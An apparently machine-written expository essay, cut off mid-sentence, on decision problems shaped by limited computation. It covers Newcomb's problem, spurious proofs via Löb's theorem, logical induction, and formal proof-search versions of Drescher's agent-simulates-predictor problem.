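# Decision problems created by limited computation: agent-simulates-predictor and related cases

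## Self-reference, and the idea that limits on computation remove it

Agent-simulates-predictor is a decision problem in which an agent loses money because it can compute what a weaker party will predict about it. It belongs to a small family of problems that are difficult because of a resource bound, meaning a limit on the time, memory or proof length that a reasoner can use. This is unusual because people mostly expect such limits to help. An example is the halting problem, where Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Real machines do stop, so the view that such paradoxes trouble only idealised reasoners is partly right, but resource bounds also create problems of their own.

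### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, and Neal (2026) sets out the standard version in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A predictor examines a person and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the person to take both. The person then chooses whether to take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The person has good reason to think that the predictor is usually right.

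| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Person one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has predicted, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and nothing the person does now can change the prediction. But with a reliable predictor, most one-boxers get $1,000,000 and most two-boxers get $1,000. People have argued about the problem for fifty-seven years without settling it. Neal favours two-boxing when the predictor works from statistical patterns. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts, and that one-boxing is then correct because the chooser cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation.

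The method of prediction matters especially when both parties are programs. A predictor that has the agent's source code can run it or try to prove something about its output. Both methods take computation, and the predictor may not have enough.

### An agent that can reason about its own program

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares a man playing a video game with a robot that lives inside the world it acts on. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and never has to think about himself. The robot has no such function, because its world includes the robot itself and the action it ends up taking. If the robot is a deterministic program with access to its own source code (possible through a standard programming trick called quining), it could work out its own action before taking it, given enough time.

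An agent that is certain of its action has trouble working out what would have happened otherwise. If it is certain that it will not do A, the probability of a result B given A is P(B and A) divided by P(A), which is 0/0. Adding a little randomness to the agent's choice makes the fraction well defined, but the result can still mislead. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. When this agent considers taking that action, it assumes that its circuits are damaged, so the action looks bad for a reason unrelated to its effects.

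A proof-searching agent uses logic instead of probability. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, I get u", and takes the action with the best payoff it has proved. The online essay *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives a version that fits in a few lines of code. There, Newcomb's problem is a program that calls the agent once to decide what goes into the opaque box and again to pay out, so the predictor is perfect. The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length. It can easily prove, without examining its own code, that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000, so it one-boxes.

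One of those theorems has a false "if" clause, since the agent does only one of the two things. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is always true. So if an agent two-boxes, "if I one-box I get $0" and "if I one-box I get a billion dollars" are both true. The essay's defence is that the agent acts on the theorem with the highest payoff among those it finds, which makes that theorem's "if" clause true. The payoff in that theorem must therefore be correct, unless arithmetic is inconsistent.

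This protects only the winning action. A comment under the essay points out that an agent that proves a poor payoff for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing will two-box, and the statement about one-boxing will then be true only because the agent never one-boxes. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action has a bad payoff, where the conclusion holds only because the agent does not take that action. An agent that first found "if I one-box I get $0" and the true figure for two-boxing, and then stopped looking, would collect $1,000 without making a logical error. When the search stops matters a good deal, because the same agent would have one-boxed if it had continued until it also found the easy theorem that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

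*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of such proofs (UDT is updateless decision theory, the approach these agents come from). The agent in that example checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it is valid, so a malicious supplier can give it a valid proof for the wrong action.

### Löb's theorem

An agent can also arrive at a spurious proof with nobody's help, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In words: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

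□(□P → P) → □P.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It seems safe to say that if our mathematics proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if our mathematics could prove that statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

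Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and their derivation also works with Newcomb's payoffs. Suppose an agent one-boxes by default, but two-boxes if it finds a proof that gives two-boxing the higher payoff. Let P be the statement "if I two-box I get $1,000, and if I one-box I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds a proof, and the agent two-boxes.
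2. It then gets $1,000, so the first half of P is true. It does not one-box, so the second half is true as well.
3. Hence if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows its own code and can prove this much.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and two-boxes.

The agent has given up $999,000, and thinking for longer would not have helped, since the derivation relies on a long search. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the choice of default makes the example contrived. An agent that has no default and tries short proofs first does well in a simple world, where the genuine proofs are short. But if the world is made harder to analyse without changing how it behaves, the spurious proof becomes the shortest one.

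*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) adds the condition that the agent must know enough about the order of its own search to infer "I will find that proof" from "a proof exists". The agents in that paper have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether a statement is provable, so a lack of computation cannot be what misleads them. The diagonal step, in which a program does the opposite of any prediction of its own action that it finds, repairs the problem. But Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that sabotages its self-knowledge, and hopes that a theory of logical uncertainty will offer something better.

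### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical statement whose truth value is fixed but has not yet been computed. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, someone can know the laws of logic and have a program's source code, and still not know what the program outputs. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it gives every logical truth probability 1, so an ideal Bayesian that knows its own code already knows its own action. This requirement is hard to relax. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, and a reasoner that starts from an imperfect assignment and updates on each theorem it proves may have beliefs that never settle.

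The best-developed answer is the logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). It is an algorithm that prices mathematical statements like a market and improves the prices at each stage of computation. Each statement is treated as a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price, between 0 and 1, serves as its probability. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, and the algorithm must set prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The classical standard rules out any set of bets that guarantees a loss, which would require knowing every logical consequence. Demski and Garrabrant describe the weaker standard as allowing only bets that rest on quickly computable parts of mathematics. Under it, a ticket on a remote digit of pi being 7 should trade at about ten cents until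 the computation reaches that digit.

### The case that bounds are a cure

The argument that self-reference troubles only unlimited reasoners has two parts, one about decidability and one about where a search stops.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues, with AI systems in mind, that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program always satisfies a given non-trivial condition on its outputs. This is because a program could contain the checking method, run it on itself, and do the opposite of what the method predicts. A time limit removes this obstacle, because the program can then be run to the end and its output checked. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work, so if its input is L bits long, trying all 2^L inputs answers any question about its outputs that can itself be checked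 by computation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) put this conclusion in the title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

Second, a limited agent may stop before it reaches the troublesome proof, because the four steps above need a long search. If the same agent stops early, it finds no proof, takes its default action, and gets the million. It also can't learn its action by simulating itself to the end, since the simulation takes at least as long as the decision.

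Both parts contain some truth, but neither goes as far as it seems to. A question can be decidable in principle and still be out of reach for everyone who needs the answer. Melo and colleagues make this point themselves. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and checking it takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to check it. They want designs that halt within about 2^80 steps, whereas a machine with just one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 states. In Newcomb's problem the predictor does the checking, and its computation is limited too.

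Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises a different objection based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. A guarantee meant to cover all finite hardware configurations at once therefore faces undecidability again. The objection does not affect the claim about one machine of known size.

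Early stopping is the weaker of the two defences. It works by luck, since spurious proofs can be short. Demski and Garrabrant say that giving up logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, does not remove the problem, and an agent only 95% sure of its situation can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about the case it considers 95% likely. Critch has also proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so a large finite limit on proof length does not remove the problem either.

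### Telling whether the bound is to blame

In principle, a time limit removes undecidability for a single program, and it also prevents the endless loop in which two programs each run the other to see what it will do. Spurious proofs remain a problem if the bound is large enough for the search to find them. Other difficulties exist only because of a bound. Agent-simulates-predictor needs a predictor too weak to run the agent it is predicting. A reasoner that has already computed a digit of pi cannot lose a bet on it, and one that thinks instantly gives up nothing by thinking. The two-part argument does not address these cases, because it considers the bound only as protection.

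One can test whether a bound creates a given difficulty by removing the bound. When two parties are involved, one can also keep both bounds and make them equal. If the difficulty disappears when the bound is removed, the bound was causing it. If it disappears when the bounds are made equal, the gap between them was the cause, and neither limit would have caused it alone. If it survives both changes, the cause lies elsewhere, probably in self-reference. The problem of spurious proofs clearly remains without the bound. Benson-Tilsen's agents have a halting oracle and no limit on search, and some of them still choose the worse action.

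Removing a limit on computation is more complicated when the reasoners model each other. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, even with unlimited time. Ordinary oracles do not help, because each kind answers questions only about machines weaker than those that use it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about machines that consult it, and which randomises where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. An equal time limit for both programs is easier to define, but if both use all of it, neither can run the other to the end and still act on the result.

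## Agent-simulates-predictor: losing by being able to compute the prediction

Agent-simulates-predictor is Newcomb's problem with the same boxes and payoffs, except that the agent has the predictor's program and enough computing power to run it in full. The predictor can't run the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute.

Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed the problem in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev published it the following year on the discussion site LessWrong, as *Example decision theory problem*, to show readers what members of a decision theory mailing list were working on. In a comment that appears in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher writes that he distilled the problem from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar difficulty, which Wei Dai and others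 had already discussed. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) The literature is still small. LessWrong's page on the topic, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, is a stub that lists eight posts.

### How the agent loses $999,000

Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT). It regards its choice as the output of a computation and compares what would follow from each possible output. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem this leads to one-boxing, because the prediction is among the things that follow from the agent's output. Drescher's agent has a second way to find out the prediction, and this changes the reasoning:

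1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what the prediction is.
2. It got this result without assuming anything about its own choice, so it treats the prediction as settled.
3. Whichever prediction it finds, two-boxing pays $1,000 more.
4. The agent two-boxes.
5. The predictor knows that the agent can run it and knows how the agent treats the result. It can therefore work through the first four steps itself, conclude that the agent will two-box, and leave the opaque box empty.
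6. The agent's simulation shows exactly this. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The fifth step explains how a weak predictor can be right about a much stronger agent. Two-boxing comes out ahead for either prediction, so the predictor doesn't need to follow the agent's long computation in detail, which it couldn't do anyway.

An agent that follows the same theory on a machine too slow to finish running the predictor doesn't know the prediction. But it knows that the predictor understands agents of its kind, so it expects the box to be full if it one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. It therefore one-boxes. The predictor foresees this by the same sort of general reasoning, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

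Drescher's diagnosis is that the powerful agent would be better off with a decision theory that doesn't two-box here, and that the predictor can tell doesn't, so slowness isn't valuable in itself. The predictor must be able to tell because an agent that one-boxes for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow could find the opaque box empty and get nothing, which is worse than the $1,000 that Drescher's agent receives.

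### Why conditioning on the action stops helping

The usual argument for one-boxing treats the agent's action as evidence about the prediction. Let F be the statement that the predictor expects one-boxing, so that the opaque box is full. The expected payoffs are

one-boxing: $1,000,000 × P(F | one-box)

two-boxing: $1,000,000 × P(F | two-box) + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and one-boxing's expected payoff is $799,000 higher.

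Once the agent has computed the prediction, P(F) is either 0 or 1. Assume the agent still gives both one-boxing and two-boxing some chance of happening. If P(F) is 0, then "F is true and I one-box" also has probability 0, because it can't be more probable than F alone. P(F | one-box) is therefore 0, and so is P(F | two-box) by the same argument. If P(F) is 1, the same argument applied to "F is false" makes both conditional probabilities 1. Either way, the probability of F doesn't depend on the action, so the expected payoffs differ only by the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. The conditional probabilities are defined here, unlike in the difficulty from *Embedded Agency*, where conditioning failed because the agent's own action had probability 0.

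A small doubt about the simulation usually doesn't help either. Suppose the agent has computed that the box is empty, allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that its simulation went wrong, and considers itself equally likely to take either action. Then P(F | one-box) is at most 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002, so one-boxing is worth at most $200, while two-boxing is worth at least $1,000.

Some people take this to show that two-boxing is correct. One of Drescher's correspondents said that the predictor might as well be a rock, since it doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that it doesn't under UDT's notion of dependence, but he asked whether that is the right notion for making decisions. He argued that UDT's use of it is not enough reason to think so. His correspondent replied that the general argument for UDT's notion might turn out to be strong enough to cover this problem too.

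The comparison with a rock fits the moment of choice, when the prediction is already made and no action will alter it. But the contents of the box depend on the kind of agent that is choosing. A rock would be the same for the powerful agent and the slower one, whereas this predictor leaves $1,000,000 for only one of them. The dispute over which of these two facts should guide a choice is close to the old dispute over Newcomb's problem. Drescher added an agent that is designed to one-box but ends up two-boxing because it can compute more.

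### Whether the set-up is coherent

One reader of Slepnev's post complained that the problem contradicts itself, because the prediction seems both to depend on the agent's decision and to be independent of it. We work out the prediction by assuming that the predictor foresees the agent's two-boxing, but we work out the agent's decision by assuming that the prediction stays the same whatever the agent decides.

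The predictor is right about what actually happens, and the agent is reasoning about what would happen if it acted otherwise. The predictor is one program with one output, "two-boxing", and the agent does two-box. When the agent considers one-boxing, it holds that output fixed and imagines the predictor being wrong. Drescher objects to this way of imagining alternatives, but it doesn't make the story contradictory.

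Another complaint in the comments is that *Example decision theory problem* doesn't specify what the predictor does if it can't reach a conclusion about the agent. The natural fix is to have the predictor leave the opaque box empty unless it has established that the agent will one-box. An agent that two-boxes gets $1,000 with or without this rule.

A more general worry is that two parties can't both predict each other. If each predicts by running the other, neither ever finishes. If one can see what the other predicts it will do, it can do something else. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, reads the halting problem as a case of an agent defying its predictor.

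In a separate discussion, someone told Nesov that if one agent can predict another, the second can't predict the first. He answered that this holds only if one of them acts against the prediction. The halting problem rules out only a predictor that succeeds with every program, and people often prove that a particular program stops. Nesov also doesn't think that an endless regress is inevitable. One can write a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program, so each contains a full description of the other.

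With Newcomb's payoffs, we can check his answer by listing all four rules that an agent could use to respond to a prediction it has computed.

| Agent's rule | If the prediction is one-boxing | If the prediction is two-boxing | Predictions that come true | Payoff if the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
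| Do what was predicted | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither | No correct prediction exists |

Mutual prediction is impossible only when the agent does the opposite of what is predicted, which is the diagonal step applied to the predictor. Nesov adds that a careful predictor can make no prediction about such an agent instead of a false one. Drescher's agent always two-boxes, so a correct prediction exists. The predictor can find it by general reasoning without running the agent, so no regress begins.

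An agent that always one-boxes is just as predictable and gets a thousand times as much money. But to follow that rule, it would have to leave $1,000 behind after computing that the opaque box is full.

### Whether the problem is fair

An agent can't be expected to do well at every problem, since some are rigged. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, describes a problem that punishes every agent except an "alphabetical decision theorist", who takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Two-boxers have long said that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way. The paper replies that the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends only on which decision the agent makes, not on how the agent reaches it.

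Chris Leong accepted that reply in 2018, but doubted whether it carries over to agent-simulates-predictor. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* he points out that the weak predictor can predict only agents whose reasoning is simple enough for it. Two agents that both one-box could then get different amounts because one reached its decision by a more complicated route. Leong wanted to know whether the problem belongs to a class in which an agent should be able to get the best result every time. He thought it could deserve attention even if it doesn't, since life is often unfair.

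One respondent suggested that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and said that Drescher's problem is a distilled form of bargaining. Leong objected that real situations can be unfair too, since in some games the other players have a reason to remove anyone who becomes too rational. Another respondent had worked out three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, but they all use idealised devices such as halting oracles, or formulas of logic in place of programs. He had found no such class for ordinary programs, and agreed with Leong that agent-simulates-predictor doesn't seem fair in spirit.

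A third answer changes the setting to a long series of these problems, in which both parties know how all the earlier ones went and the predictor is a logical inductor, the market-like algorithm described earlier. The predictor would learn from the record how the agent tends to act, whatever the agent's source code looks like. Only the agent's policy would then matter, so the problem looks fair again.

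I think the series does restore fairness, but it also gives the agent an ordinary reason to one-box, namely to be trusted next time.

That reason does not apply in the last round. An agent that cares only about money still to come will two-box there, and a predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty. One-boxing in the round before would therefore not improve the last round's payoff, so the agent has no reason to do it, and the same reasoning extends back towards the first round.

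The respondents also disagreed about whether fairness is worth defining. One saw no reason to define a class of problems that excludes this one, since a decision theory might handle it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong's intuition was that doing well on this problem has to mean doing worse on others. The reply was that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces, then apply whichever theory does best on that kind. This combined procedure is itself a decision theory, so a theory that does well on both kinds ought to exist. The argument is good, but it leaves out the predictor, which has to foresee the combined procedure as well. The agent would have to identify the problem in a way that is quick and simple enough for a weak predictor to follow, and finish doing so before it had computed the prediction and acted on it.

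Leong is right that the agent's way of thinking affects its payoff. But the alphabetical problem rewards only one particular method, while this problem rewards any method that leads to one-boxing, provided the predictor can see that it does. People often demand similar assurance from one another, for example when a lender wants to know that a borrower will repay.

### Why the agent can't simply ignore the result

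If knowing the prediction costs the agent $999,000, the obvious remedy is to disregard it. Readers suggested versions of this to Slepnev soon after he published the problem. One asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some length N leads to only $1,000. The reply was that an agent could well prove this, but that the decision theories of the time gave it no way to respond. Only using the long proof does harm, so an agent that found it and then ignored it would succeed, but those theories didn't include that option.

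The reader then proposed that a proof should be able to take its own length into account. The reader argued that both parties can work out that long proofs lead to $1,000 or nothing, so the agent would prefer a short proof that leads to $1,000,000. Slepnev answered that he would like a decision theory that did such things automatically when necessary, but that the one he had formalised didn't.

It is hard to specify when the situation calls for ignoring a result. Suppose that a program with no information about the agent fills the box according to some digit of pi, and the agent computes the digit. The agent should obviously take both boxes, and if it ignored the result it would forgo $1,000. At the moment of choice, the payoff calculations look exactly the same as in Drescher's problem. The problems differ in how the box's contents were determined, so a rule for ignoring results has to depend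 on where a result came from as well as what it is.

Another suggestion in the comments on *Example decision theory problem* was that the agent simulate the predictor twice, once imagining itself two-boxing and once imagining itself one-boxing for whatever reason. The imagined one-boxer does better, so the real agent one-boxes, and the predictor foresees this. But the predictor is a fixed program, so it gives the same answer in both runs unless the second run describes a different agent. In that case, the agent is comparing kinds of agent it could be, which amounts to choosing a policy before computing the prediction.

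Nesov proposed that the agent decide early, using only a small part of its computing power, so that it never simulates the predictor. The weak predictor then has only a short piece of reasoning to follow and may be able to foresee one-boxing. To avoid learning the prediction too soon, the agent also adopts a diagonal rule. If it finds within the first few steps that the predictor expects one-boxing, it two-boxes. Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't then expect two-boxing, and Nesov answered that the agent should decide before the rule applies. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and called this a potentially show-stopping problem. Nesov replied that it might be a good idea to treat all sorts of facts this way, but that he was offering a trick and not a complete decision procedure. He listed a proof that both parties one-box among the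 open problems.

Drescher devised two variants meant to block any remedy based on stopping early. In one, the agent gets no payoff unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". A commenter replied that the agent could commit to one-boxing first and finish the simulation afterwards, so the predictor would only have to follow the agent as far as the commitment. Drescher objected that the agent's possible outputs are now whole simulations with a choice attached. The agent can't prove that any of them pays more than zero until it has proved that the simulation is correct, so it isn't clear when it would make the commitment. The commenter suggested an agent that splits its output into parts and chooses each part separately, but admitted that this agent would need rules for splitting the output and might have trouble proving that it would produce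 the right simulation later.

Drescher's other variant is harder to get around. The full simulation serves as the key to an encrypted description of the problem, so the agent can't learn the rules, or decide how to act on them, before it has done the computation that harms it. Its only remaining option is to ignore the result. Drescher asked what principle would tell a UDT agent to disregard inferences it has already made, and the commenter had no good answer.

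### Changing each side's computing power

If the agent has too little computing power to finish running the predictor, it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, provided that the predictor can follow its reasoning. An agent with unlimited computation still learns the prediction, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. The limit on the agent's computation therefore does not cause the loss.

If the same agent faces a predictor strong enough to run it to the end, the agent can no longer compute the prediction before choosing, because running the predictor would include running itself. The problem becomes the ordinary Newcomb's problem again, and the agent one-boxes for $1,000,000. But if the predictor, however strong, still relies on the short general argument instead of running the agent, the agent can reproduce that argument and loses the same $999,000.

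For the same reason, equal limits don't determine whether the agent loses. If both sides have a million steps and the predictor reaches its conclusion in a thousand, the agent can easily run those thousand steps. If the predictor instead spends most of its million steps tracing the agent's computation, the agent may not have enough steps to simulate the predictor and act on the result. So the loss depends on how much computation the predictor uses compared with how much the agent has available. A strict limit on the predictor creates the problem in the sense that it keeps the predictor's computation small. But even with no limit on either side, the agent loses to a predictor that reasons in general terms.

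An agent can also learn the prediction without computing it. Drescher's *Good and Real* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees $1,000,000 in the box, whatever its computing power. UDT handles this version by deciding in advance what to do on seeing a full box and sticking to that decision. This doesn't protect it from facts it works out for itself, so it can still lose when it has enough computing power to compute the prediction.

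## Agent-simulates-predictor with proof-searching programs

Drescher's description leaves general reasoning about an agent undefined when both parties are programs, and one might doubt that any real predictor could do it. Slepnev's 2011 post includes an exact version of the problem in which both parties search for proofs. Later versions by Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor include theorems about when the agent loses.

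### Two limits on the length of proofs

Let A be the agent's action, with A = 1 for one-boxing and A = 2 for two-boxing, and let U be its payoff. Slepnev's agent generates every proof up to length M and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. His predictor generates every proof up to a much smaller length N, and if it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the boxes to match. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent lacks, which says that the agent's proof system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation).

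With this axiom, the predictor can reason as follows:

1. The agent searches far enough to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds some amount X. The predictor doesn't need to know what X is.
2. The agent will therefore also prove "if A = 1 then U = X" and "if A = 2 then U = X + $1,000".
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. It must then have found another proof, which says that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
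4. One-boxing can't pay two different amounts, so the agent's system proves that A is not 1. But the agent does one-box, and its system can prove this too, by tracing the program step by step.
5. The agent's system would then be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out. So the agent two-boxes.

This argument is short no matter how large M is, so the predictor finds it within its own limit and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

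One reader thought that the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage, but added that the two parties can't both have it. If each system had an axiom asserting that the other is consistent, both would be inconsistent. Suppose the agent's system were inconsistent. The predictor's system could then prove this, contradicting its own axiom, so it would be inconsistent too. The agent's system can prove this implication. If it also had an axiom asserting that the predictor's system is consistent, it could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.

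The same reader argued that without the axiom the predictor would find no proof of the agent's action. This may be because the proof would be too long. For any number n, standard set theory can prove that it contains no contradiction of length n or less, but the proof gets longer as n grows. The axiom lets the predictor conclude in one line that the agent's system is consistent up to length M. Without it, the predictor would need a proof that grows with M, and its own limit N is far smaller than M.

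### A lemma about strong axioms and long computations

LaVictoire's 2015 version replaces the special axiom with two familiar systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC is the set theory that usually serves as the foundation of mathematics. ZFC proves everything that PA proves, and also that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. One party searches only through ZFC proofs up to length N, while the other searches through PA proofs of any length. (In a fully finite version, the second party has a limit much higher than N.) The short ZFC search represents general understanding, and the long PA search represents detailed simulation.

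Both of his results rely on a lemma. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC can prove in about log N symbols that A finishes within N steps. Then ZFC can also prove, in about log N symbols, that

A = 1 if and only if PA proves that A = 1.

If PA proves that A = 1, then A = 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if A returns 1, it does so after a limited number of steps, and writing out those steps in PA gives a proof that A = 1. ZFC only has to prove that this PA proof exists, without writing it out. Proving its existence takes little more space than stating the time limit, and a limit of a million steps takes seven digits to state.

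A comment under the post corrected LaVictoire's estimate that PA's proof takes a fixed multiple of N steps. The commenter pointed out that the number of symbols matters more, because it determines how long an exhaustive search takes to find the proof. Each line in the record of the program's run has to describe the program's memory, which can hold about N symbols after N steps, so N lines can take about N² symbols. The commenter called the point unimportant and expected the growth to be polynomial at worst. The correction doesn't affect the lemma, because ZFC's short proof doesn't contain the long record.

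### One-boxing when the agent has the stronger axioms

In the favorable case, the predictor searches all proofs in PA. If it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it fills the opaque box. If it finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, or finds no proof either way, it leaves the box empty.

The agent goes through all ZFC proofs up to length N several times. On its first pass it looks for a proof that either action leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It acts on the first such proof it finds, and two-boxes if it finds none. Checking every proof up to length N takes exponentially many steps, but "2 to the power N" takes hardly more space to write than N does, so the lemma still applies. LaVictoire shows that if N is large enough, the agent one-boxes and the box is full:

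1. By the lemma, ZFC proves that if A = 1, then PA proves that A = 1. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box. So ZFC proves "if A = 1 then U = $1,000,000".
2. In the same way, ZFC proves "if A = 2 then U = $1,000".
3. Suppose the agent's first pass turned up a proof of "if A = 2 then U = $1,001,000". Together with the true figure of $1,000, this would prove that A is not 2. But the agent would act on the proof and two-box, and ZFC could prove that as well, by tracing the agent. ZFC would be inconsistent.
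4. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, or that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000.
5. The first proof that the agent finds is therefore the one that gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing. It one-boxes. Since it finishes in finite time, PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

The order of the search matters. The agent starts with the highest payoffs, so it would act on any exaggerated claim it proved, which would make the claim false. It also stops before reaching the low payoffs, where a spurious proof that one-boxing pays nothing could have misled it.

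The agent can prove only that the prediction will match its action, not what the prediction is. This is enough for it to prefer one-boxing.

### Two-boxing when the predictor has the stronger axioms

LaVictoire then swaps the two systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs, starting with the highest payoff as before. An unlimited search never ends if no proof exists, so this agent needs a halting oracle to determine when that is the case.

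The lemma now applies to the predictor, since it is the program with a known time limit. Let F again be the statement that the predictor expects one-boxing, so that the box is full. ZFC proves that F is true if and only if PA proves F, and the same holds for the statement that the box is empty. The rest of the argument goes through both possibilities:

1. Suppose the box is full. PA proves this, and therefore proves "if A = 2 then U = $1,001,000". The agent finds the proof on its first pass. It can't have acted on a claim that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, because the claim would then be false, and PA proves nothing false. So the agent two-boxes.
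2. Suppose the box is empty. PA proves this, and therefore proves "if A = 2 then U = $1,000". Any claim of a higher payoff would be false once the agent acted on it, so PA doesn't prove one. The agent two-boxes again.
3. The agent two-boxes in either case. This whole argument is short in ZFC, because it needs only the lemma and the soundness of PA. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

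| Agent's proofs | Predictor's proofs | Agent's action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to length N | PA, no limit | One-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| PA, no limit | ZFC, up to length N | Two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |

The agent follows the same rule in both rows. The theorem in the lower row confirms Drescher's informal argument, including its most surprising claim, that a predictor with a short search can be certain of what an agent with an endless search will do.

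### Whether the losing agent is right to two-box

Another comment under LaVictoire's post pointed out that the losing agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The same is true in Slepnev's version. For all the agent can prove, the predictor's axioms might be contradictory, and its prediction would then be no evidence of what the agent will do. One could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes.

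The commenter was still worried that PA proves "if I one-box I get $0" but not "if I one-box I get $1,000,000". Both statements are true in ordinary logic because the agent never one-boxes, so an agent that proved both or neither would at least be treating them alike. This agent proves the first by tracing the predictor, seeing that the box is empty, and holding that fact fixed while it considers one-boxing. PA can't prove the second, because the agent would then act on the proof, one-box, and get nothing, which would make the statement false.

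The worry seems better founded than the excuse, because giving the agent the missing trust doesn't change what it does. Suppose we add to PA the axiom that whatever ZFC proves about programs is true, and that the enlarged system is itself sound. The agent can still trace the predictor, and it takes both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. But the predictor can no longer prove that the agent's system is consistent, so it loses its short argument and leaves the box empty because it has found no proof. The agent gets $1,000, as before.

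### The same loss with no finite limits

In LaVictoire's losing case, the agent's proof search is unlimited but the predictor's is not, so the predictor's limit might still cause the loss. Taylor proposed a version without any finite limit, and LaVictoire wrote it up. In this version, the agent and the predictor both have oracles, but one oracle is stronger than the other.

The weaker kind is the halting oracle. It can settle any statement that every whole number passes some test, provided a program can carry out the test on each number in finite time. Logicians call these Π1 statements. "PA is consistent" is one of them, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. If a Π1 statement is false, a search through the numbers eventually finds an exception, but if it is true, the search runs forever. A halting oracle gives the answer at once. It can also determine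 whether ZFC proves a given statement, since a program can list all of ZFC's proofs.

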